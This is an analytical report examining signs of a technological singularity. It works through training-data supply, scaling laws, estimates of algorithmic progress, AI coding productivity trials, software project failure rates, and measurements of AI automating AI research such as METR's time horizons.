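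The dates are so close because the datasets grow quickly. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the datasets for large language models were doubling every eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At that pace, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about May 2027, after just over three doublings. Raising the estimate of the stock tenfold, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, moves the date by little more than two years, from spring 2026 to mid-2028.

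By the same figures, processing is also growing faster than data in AI training. If the computing power used in training doubles every five months and the data every eight, the computation spent on each token doubles about every 13 months.

Developers have found several ways to manage with less new text. The simplest is to reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much new text.

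Another is synthetic data, text that a model writes for training. Alibaba used earlier models to write some of the mathematics and code in Qwen3's training data. Errors can build up when models train on such text. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The later models first lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produced nonsense. Other researchers found that the damage largely disappears if developers add synthetic text to the human text rather than replacing it.

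Reinforcement learning changes the problem more deeply because computing power can partly replace data. A model tries to solve a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The developer needs problems and a reliable way to check solutions, but no human has to write the solutions. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to legal arguments or historical essays, and the supply of human writing may still be the limit there.

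Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out during a period that began this year, but progress has continued. Even prediction of ordinary text, which a shortage should affect first, improved greatly between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this improvement came from new text, synthetic text or algorithmic progress, because the leading companies do not publish their training data. But a shortage severe enough to prevent a singularity should already be visible in these results, and so far it is not.

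The ability of AI systems to produce their own training data is a weak sign of an approaching singularity, although it resembles the cycle in Good's intelligence explosion. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. It did not go on to improve at anything else. Self-made data can greatly improve a system within a field that has clear rules for success, but ordinary progress would also produce that kind of improvement.

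### Two arguments that data growth rules out a singularity

Makarenko argued that there would be no singularity because the growth of data must level off. He took seven annual figures for the volume of digital data, from 2006 to 2012, the last of which were forecasts. An exponential curve fitted them with a correlation of 0.9997, but he rejected it because it implied that by 2342 the world would produce more bits in a year than there are elementary particles in the universe. A logistic curve fitted slightly better, with a correlation of 0.9999, and levelled off at 13.2 zettabytes a year. On that curve, production would reach 90% of the ceiling by 2020.

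For 2020, Makarenko's logistic formula gives 11.8 zettabytes, less than a fifth of IDC's estimate of 64.2. The exponential that he rejected gives 63.7, but for 2025 it gives about 480, far above IDC's forecast of 181. Growth did slow, as he expected, but at a level many times higher than his ceiling. Like Modis and Jin's group, he had fitted a ceiling before growth had clearly slowed.

Makarenko was right that exponential growth cannot continue until 2342, when the world would run out of particles. But that limit is too distant to affect whether a singularity arrives first. Vinge expected one by 2030, more than three centuries earlier.

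He argued for the ceiling by claiming that people are the main source and consumers of digital data, so data must level off when population does. He conceded that computers might one day produce much of the traffic among themselves. If AI agents come to write, read and exchange most of the world's data, data need not level off with population, and this is most likely to happen in the case he wanted to exclude.

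*The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) argued that the internet would run out of electricity and collapse before any singularity. "Noosphere" is an old name for the sphere of human thought, which the paper identified with the internet. It used an estimate that the internet consumed 2% of the world's electricity, the output of 30 nuclear power stations, and assumed that the internet's data would grow exponentially. On that basis, the internet would need the output of 1,500 stations by about 2062, which was all the electricity in the world.

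His arithmetic does not support the date. He wrote that data double every two years, but with the growth constant in his model, 2, they grow more than sevenfold every year. His figure for the data stored in 2045 is smaller than his figure for 2030, apparently because he used a different growth rate for each. His electricity figures grow linearly, not exponentially, rising two percentage points a year from 2% in 2013 to 66% in 2045 and 100% in 2062.

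Repeating the calculation with data that actually double every two years puts the crisis much earlier. An increase from 2% to 100% is fiftyfold, or between five and six doublings, so the internet would have used all of the world's electricity by about 2024. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity that year.

Lahoz-Beltra assumed that each byte would always need as much electricity as it did in 2013, but engineers have kept reducing the amount. The leading AI chips, for example, have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, by Epoch AI's estimate. He recognised that better technology could change the outcome, and proposed computers that use DNA for memory as a way to reach a singularity. His argument is therefore that a singularity is impossible with the hardware of 2013, which few people would dispute. Electricity may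 still limit AI, but nobody can work out when from the volume of data.

Both papers also assume that a singularity would need the volume of data to grow without limit. None of the three main meanings of the term requires this. Good's machine needs to design machines better than people do, and it might do so with less data than people use now.

### Bytes and what they are worth

A large number of bytes can hold little distinct information, as a comparison by Hilbert and López shows. The DNA in one adult's body holds about 10²² bytes, more than all the world's storage devices held in 2007, but almost all of it is repetition. Their figures imply that a single cell carries about 750 megabytes, roughly the contents of one compact disc, and that the body contains about 60 trillion copies.

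Growth in stored data is an indicator with the same weakness, because much of the data consists of copies and the growth would probably continue with or without a singularity. Even in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, storage is the last kind of hardware to stop improving, so its growth barely helps distinguish that future from one with a singularity.

Computation per stored byte is a more useful indicator. In Vinge's chain of failures, customers lose interest in faster processors while storage is still growing, so the ratio should stop rising and begin to fall some time before storage levels off. The ratio rose in every period that Hilbert and López covered, and AI chips have probably made it rise faster since. Several years of decline would be a sign that the chain had begun.

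## Is software keeping pace with hardware?

In AI, software has probably improved faster than hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while by most estimates better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given result several-fold a year. The evidence of improvement is weaker for ordinary software, because large projects still go badly wrong and no reliable data series shows that they do so less often. Vinge worried that software would fall so far behind that nobody could use better hardware. This is hard to test, partly because it requires a scale for software's effectiveness and he never chose one.

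### A millionfold gain in twenty steps

Under Vinge's half-joking logarithmic law, each doubling of hardware power increases software effectiveness by the same amount. A millionfold improvement in hardware is about 20 doublings, so it gives software only 20 equal steps. If hardware doubles every two years, this takes about 40 years, and effectiveness rises linearly throughout.

Whether 20 steps is a lot depends on how you measure a step. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Older chess programs gained very roughly 60 Elo points each time their computers doubled in speed, which fits Vinge's law. But 60 points multiply the odds by 10^(60/400), or about 1.41, so every two doublings of speed doubled the odds. Progress that looks disappointingly linear in Elo points is therefore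 exponential in odds. At that rate, 20 doublings add 1,200 points, and the program should outscore its former self by 1,000 to 1.

### What AI scaling laws measure

AI researchers have a measured version of Vinge's law, or at least of something close to it. When they train language models with more computation, the loss (the average error in predicting text) falls along a predictable curve:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α

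C is the computation, L∞ is a floor on the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a tenfold increase in resources multiplies the loss above this floor by 10^−α. The formula holds only over a middle range. A model with very little data can only make its best guess, and with a great deal it approaches the floor.

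*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) puts the exponents typically between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. At 0.05, it takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the resources. The table shows how an excess loss of 100 falls over a millionfold gain in resources when the exponent is 0.1.

| Hardware | Steps under Vinge's law | Excess loss | Accuracy, as 1 ÷ excess loss (start = 1) |
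|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 5 | 71 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 35 | 2.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 25 | 4.0 |

AI does worse than Vinge's law when judged by excess loss, because each set of five doublings removes less than the one before (29 points, then 21, 15 and 10). The reciprocals of the same figures, shown in the last column, rise by more with each set. *On the Smallness* calls this regime unsustainable. It also reports a common objection that developers do not try to drive the loss to zero, so the cost of halving it may be a poor measure of what they get for their money.

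Small gains in accuracy per step may let models finish much longer tasks. Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes H steps with probability p^H, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests can make progress look as if it is fading when the length of task a model can finish is growing exponentially. A model that starts at 50% accuracy per step doubles that length when it reaches 71%, and doubles it again at 84%, 92% and 96%. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that the model never corrects itself, neither of which is true of a real agent.

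The argument is sound, but longer tasks would still need much more hardware. When accuracy is nearly perfect, doubling the length of task a model can complete means halving its errors per step. If those errors fell as slowly as the loss in the table, each halving would need a thousand times more hardware. Progress has been far quicker than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. Hardware alone cannot explain that pace if the exponents are this small.

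Results differ on other scales. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Vinge's law predicts such a straight line when hardware grows exponentially. But the line is straight partly because the index works rather like Elo, where equal differences in score represent equal ratios of odds. The line also became more than twice as steep because of a change in software. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured effectiveness by how long tasks took. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with the help of one of 13 models, and each year of model progress cut their time by about 8%. The experiment attributed 44% of the gain to better algorithms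 and the rest to more computation.

### How fast the methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computation it saves in training. If one model needs 100 units of computation to reach some level of ability, and a model released a year later needs 20, progress was fivefold that year. The saving may come from better data as much as from better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

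One way to estimate how fast software is improving is to choose a level of ability and plot how much computation successive AI models needed to reach it. Few models are at any one level, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the computation. At that rate, software would improve 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to computation, ability and release date, and attribute to software any gains that computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate total factor productivity. Errors in the statistical model also affect the software estimate. One common assumption, that all companies have equally good software on a given day, is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting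 it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

Estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found gains of four- to eightfold a year, depending on the family of models and the method. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a figure of tenfold, but only as a loose guess.

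Controlled experiments give lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions individually reduced the computation needed by less than half. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings. That left most of the supposed 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 unexplained.

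The proposed explanation is that some inventions work better at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, after 2017. In the experiments, its advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, well short of that year's largest, gave a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data gave another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At the scale of a small academic experiment, the whole gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold expected from Moore's law over ten years. So software improved faster than hardware for companies that could afford large training runs, and may have improved more slowly than hardware for everyone else. The extrapolation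 is the weak point, because the older networks in the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the training runs the result describes.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. Over the period, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. These were again small models, and the test left out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

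| Source | Improvement per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 8-fold | 1 to 10 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 6.3-fold | – |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | – |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

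*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Every estimate in the table exceeds that rate, though the last does so only slightly. Spending on hardware has also grown 2.5-fold a year, and the paper conservatively estimates the combined effect of chips, spending and algorithms at tenfold a year.

The combined rate of growth in effective computation, tenfold a year, has let AI improve despite its small exponents. If α is 0.1, halving the excess loss takes ten doublings of effective computation. Those would take 17 years with cheaper hardware alone, but take three at the combined rate. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues more generally that the exponent determines how severe the diminishing returns are, and the pace of efficiency gains determines how quickly they can be overcome.

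Patel and Han argue that their measurements leave out the main benefit of better model designs, which is making it possible for companies to use more hardware. Larger training runs tend to break down because the calculations become unstable, memory runs out, or thousands of chips wait for one another. Much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles. Programmers fail at this same task in Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" scenario.

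It also means software progress and hardware growth are harder to separate than the table suggests. If the biggest efficiency gains appear only at the biggest scale, some of what looks like new ideas is a few old ideas becoming more effective as scale grows, and a halt in hardware growth would slow software progress too. This matters a great deal for the prospect of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In Tadepalli's simulations, such an explosion never occurs when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of the plausible range, and occurs 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth.

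### The falling price of a test score

Prices are easier to observe than training runs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, recorded the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game puzzles. They fall fastest, by 75-fold a year, when a level of performance is new, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

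Epoch AI's figures do not show how much of this is due to software. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates software's contribution using data from April 2024 to November 2025, when it found that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers looked separately at open-weight models, because anyone can run these and competition should keep their price close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about threefold a year, which they credit to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, a threefold gain is about two-thirds of a fivefold fall and half of a tenfold one.

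Applying this to the 13-fold figure takes some guesswork. If hardware contributes 1.5-fold, the other causes together must contribute about 8.7-fold. Software probably accounts for 3- to 8.7-fold, with thinner profit margins making up the difference. As a reader of Epoch AI's summary objected, investors also cover heavy losses at AI companies, so subsidies may explain some of the decline.

Market prices offer a partial check. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and early September. That is about threefold a year, far below 13-fold, perhaps because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models instead of buying last year's capabilities at this year's lower prices. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of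 renting AI chips rose over 2026 while token prices dropped. Cheaper hardware is therefore an unlikely cause of the fall in token prices.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and Lynch's group found that the price of running frontier models on tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. Higher spending mattered much less on tests of coding and competition mathematics. Vinge listed software bloat with less and less payoff as a sign against a singularity. Frontier models are certainly bloated, but the same score costs a small fraction of the original price a year or two later, so the payoff does not seem to be shrinking.

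### Who writes the code

In 2007 the first symptom on Vinge's list was that "software creation continues as the province of software engineering". Taken literally, this does little to distinguish one future from another, because he also expected plenty of engineering near a singularity. In 2005 he had divided near-singularity software into three groups: small programs that people can prove correct, projects that suit ordinary engineering, and "Mongo Projects", which are huge, badly specified and very much wanted. He looked to other methods, among them programming as "training/teaching", only for the last group. Large language models match that group well, because no one could write a full specification for a general assistant, and developers train one instead of programming it rule by rule.

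The trained systems now write ordinary code themselves. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and early in 2026 it put the share at about half. Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that Claude wrote 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. The shares are lower elsewhere. A study of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, estimated that AI wrote almost 30% of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. A figure of 26.9% for code in production circulated in early 2026, for example in the blog post *METR Redesigns Its AI Productivity Study* (2026). One tool, Claude Code, accounted for about 4% of all additions to GitHub at about the same time, according to METR (2026).

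These figures are not comparable. Some include lines that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool, others include work that an agent did alone, and companies that sell coding tools have a reason to count generously. A high share of AI-written code also doesn't necessarily mean more or better software, since AI can write long code where a person would have written something short. The figures do show that the work has moved from typing code to specifying and checking it. The product is still source code that people test, review and repair, so software engineering continues.

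### Trials with programmers

Early controlled trials suggested that AI coding tools make programmers more productive. In an experiment published in 2023, 95 programmers wrote a small web server from scratch, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Field experiments with almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

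By contrast, a METR trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The 16 participants did 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, which casts doubt on self-reported gains from AI.

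The trial's results are now dated, and METR had trouble measuring the effect again in a follow-up. The new study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect. But developers increasingly refused to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

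TFD (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and put the average speedup at 6%. It was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted a substantial gain, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. The higher figure for those tasks fits METR's suspicion, since the tasks people withheld were presumably ones with large expected gains. The tools have also improved since the trial was under way. If time horizons kept doubling every four to seven months, they have doubled two or three times since then. Another trial of the same design would be even harder to run, because fewer programmers would agree to do half their tasks without AI.

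Faster coding shortens a project only in proportion to the share of time spent coding. Dubach (2026) puts coding at 25% to 35% of the software lifecycle, with the rest going to work such as design, review and testing. If coding takes 30% of the time, doubling its speed shortens the project by 15%, and even instant coding would shorten it by only 30%. AI can help with the other stages too, but a team that produces twice as much code has twice as much to review.

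### Code that someone has to maintain

Programmers may later have to spend the time they save now on repairs. GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code, examined 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. The share that was copied and pasted rose from about 8% to 12%, while the share that programmers had moved, usually to tidy and reuse existing code, fell from about 25% to under 10%. The timing suggests that AI is the cause, though other habits also changed in those years.

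A Carnegie Mellon University study made a better comparison by matching about 800 open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. The researchers concluded that the extra complexity slowed later work, which is a small-scale example of the bloat Vinge described.

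The one randomised test of maintenance is more reassuring. Markus Borg and colleagues had programmers add features to a web application, some with AI and some without. A second group then developed the code further without AI, not knowing which code had been written with its help. The second group was no slower with the AI-assisted code, and its quality was about the same. But the project was small and the delay short, and in large systems maintenance problems tend to build up over years.

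In early 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Benchmarks that run only such tests therefore overstate how much finished work AI produces.

### Projects that fail

Vinge expected software projects to fail "in more and more spectacular ways". The best-known statistics on software project failure come from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. The report found that companies cancelled 31% of their software projects, finished only 16% on time and on budget, and overran their budgets by an average of 189%. Consultants and government advisers quoted these numbers for decades.

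Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold reviewed the Standish report in 2006 and found that comparable surveys had average overruns of about 33%. They suspected that Standish had selected for failures, because it seemed to have asked managers for stories of projects that went wrong. In 2010 Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef raised the more basic objection that Standish defined success as meeting the original estimate, so a company that padded its estimates could look more successful than one that estimated honestly. These criticisms don't show that large projects go well, but they do mean that the 189% figure should no longer be used.

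Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier at Oxford compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects. In 2011 they reported an average overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five in six must have averaged about 8% under budget. Later work by Flyvbjerg's group on more than 5,000 projects found the same pattern, with most projects near their budgets and a long tail of extreme overruns.

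The long tail makes it difficult to tell whether failures are becoming more common. If observers follow 100 large projects a year and expect 17 disasters, chance alone will often produce anything from 10 to 24, and a real increase from 17 to 22 could go unnoticed for years. The available trends are mildly downward. The share of projects that Standish classed as failed fell from 31% in 1994 to about 19% in both 2015 and 2020, and two surveys by Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru found cancellation rates of 16% in 2005 and 12% in 2007. All these figures predate coding agents, and no comparable figures cover projects that companies began with them.

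Individual failures of administrative software are easy to find, but they are barely relevant to Vinge's symptom, which concerned projects that try to exploit growing hardware power. Britain's health service began to dismantle its national records programme in 2011, after spending a decade and billions of pounds on it. Birmingham's city council switched to a new finance system in 2022 with a budget of about £20 million, and the expected cost has since passed £100 million. Patient records and accounts do not strain modern hardware, and such projects usually fail because the requirements are muddled or the organisations will not change how they work.

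Training runs for large AI models are the projects that best fit Vinge's description, and some of them disappoint. In April 2025 Meta announced Behemoth, a model with almost two trillion parameters, then postponed its release when the results fell short. Companies seldom publicise such failures, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate they would need to test his prediction properly.

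## Is AI taking over research, including research on AI?

AI systems now do much of the routine work of AI research, and at one leading company they have probably helped to double the pace of progress. No measurement yet shows that the pace will keep rising by itself, as an intelligence explosion requires. Of all the proposed signs, AI's contribution to AI research is closest to Good's mechanism, which starts when machines become better than people at designing machines. It is a more direct sign than a record score on a science exam, which only shows what a machine can do, because a machine that speeds up work on its successor is already taking part in the process Good described.

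Good assumed that each improvement would make the next one as easy or easier. Researchers have since restated that assumption as a condition they can try to estimate.

### The feedback condition

Imagine a company with a fixed number of chips, where AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of its software. If new methods let the same AI system run on half the computation, A doubles, and the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let E be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has gone into the field so far. A common simplification links the two as follows, with both set to 1 at the start:

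A = E^r

The exponent r is the return on research effort. Each time cumulative effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times. Because AI does all the research, effort builds up at a speed proportional to A:

dE/dt = c·A = c·E^r

This is the equation used earlier to calculate dates for a singularity, with ε equal to r − 1. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and exponential if r is exactly 1, while the percentage growth rate falls over time if r is below 1.

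Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. The AI researchers finish that work sooner if efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, and later if it has less than doubled. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r during each doubling, the next doubling takes 2/2^r times as long. In this invented example, the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of cumulative effort | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
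|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 3rd | 18.2 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 4th | 22.4 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 5th | 27.6 | 12 | 4.0 |

With an r of 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months, though physical limits would end the process long before that. With an r of 0.7, the software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last, even with no humans slowing the work. A company could therefore automate all of its AI research without setting off an explosion.

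Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated it at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, gave a middle estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

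These estimates are only as reliable as the figures for software progress behind them. Suppose cumulative research effort has doubled every year. If software efficiency tripled each year, as Ho and his colleagues estimated, it doubled 1.6 times a year, so r is 1.6. If it grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, as in Patel and Han's experiments with small models, r is only 0.65. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning, so their figure is probably too low for this purpose. Still, whether an explosion is possible on these estimates depends on how software progress is measured.

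### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The estimates of r use data from years when companies were adding chips as well as staff, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. On fixed hardware, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally at first and the elasticity is 1, ten times as much labour with the same chips raises research output 3.2-fold (the square root of 10), and a hundred times as much raises it tenfold. With the same starting point but an elasticity of two-thirds, the gains are only 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold, and no amount of labour could raise output more than fourfold. Even an elasticity of 1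 makes an explosion much harder, because research then speeds up with the square root of A, so r has to be above 2.

Those who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many test models, and the threshold for r returns to 1. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ones, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping failing runs early.

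This works only if small experiments predict large-scale results well enough. Gundlach and Fogelson's group found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks was much larger at large scale, so a small test could have led researchers to undervalue it. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, more efficient software won't increase the number of useful experiments that fixed hardware can run.

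In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether research labour can substitute for computing power. The two appeared to be good substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted only the computation available for experiments. When they also accounted for the growing size of the leading models, labour and computing power appeared to be complements, which would mean that a shortage of chips holds back research. The question remains open because the answer depends on which method is used.

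### Three meanings of "taking over"

People who say AI is taking over research may mean that AI does more of the tasks, that laboratories produce more research, or that AI itself is improving faster. Only faster improvement is directly relevant to the feedback condition, but most of the available figures are about the tasks AI does.

As with coding, the work that people still do limits the gain in speed. If AI instantly did 46% of research and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.9, times as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast. More research also doesn't guarantee faster progress, since discoveries may get harder to make as a field matures.

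### What OpenAI's agents do

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, agents in its research organisation ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures activity, and an agent can run for a long time without producing useful results.

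The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November and estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
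| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and delegate only those.

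People still direct most of the research. In its September post, OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of those successes over the previous six months.

### METR's time horizon

OpenAI's figures come from tasks its staff happened to need done. METR instead gives every AI system the same set of tasks, mostly in software, and expresses the result as a length of human working time. METR introduced this "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* divides the calculation into three steps, summarized below.

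1. Skilled people do the tasks, which range from a few seconds to several hours or more, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. METR chooses h and b to match the results.
3. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

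If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the system completes half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure the system's own working time, which may be much shorter.

The horizon has grown from a few seconds for 2019 models to more than a working day. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could measure.

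In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period (3.6-fold a year), but every 130.8 days since 2023 (6.9-fold a year). Its previous set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. Progress has sped up on either set, but the doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter on the new one.

METR's test has too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. When a system can do nearly all of them, the test no longer shows its limit. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, the best models would now be at about 60 hours, but the same relative uncertainty would give a range of 26 to 330 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay experts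 to spend weeks or months on each one. For many of its existing long tasks, it has had to guess how long a person would take.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertain or guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

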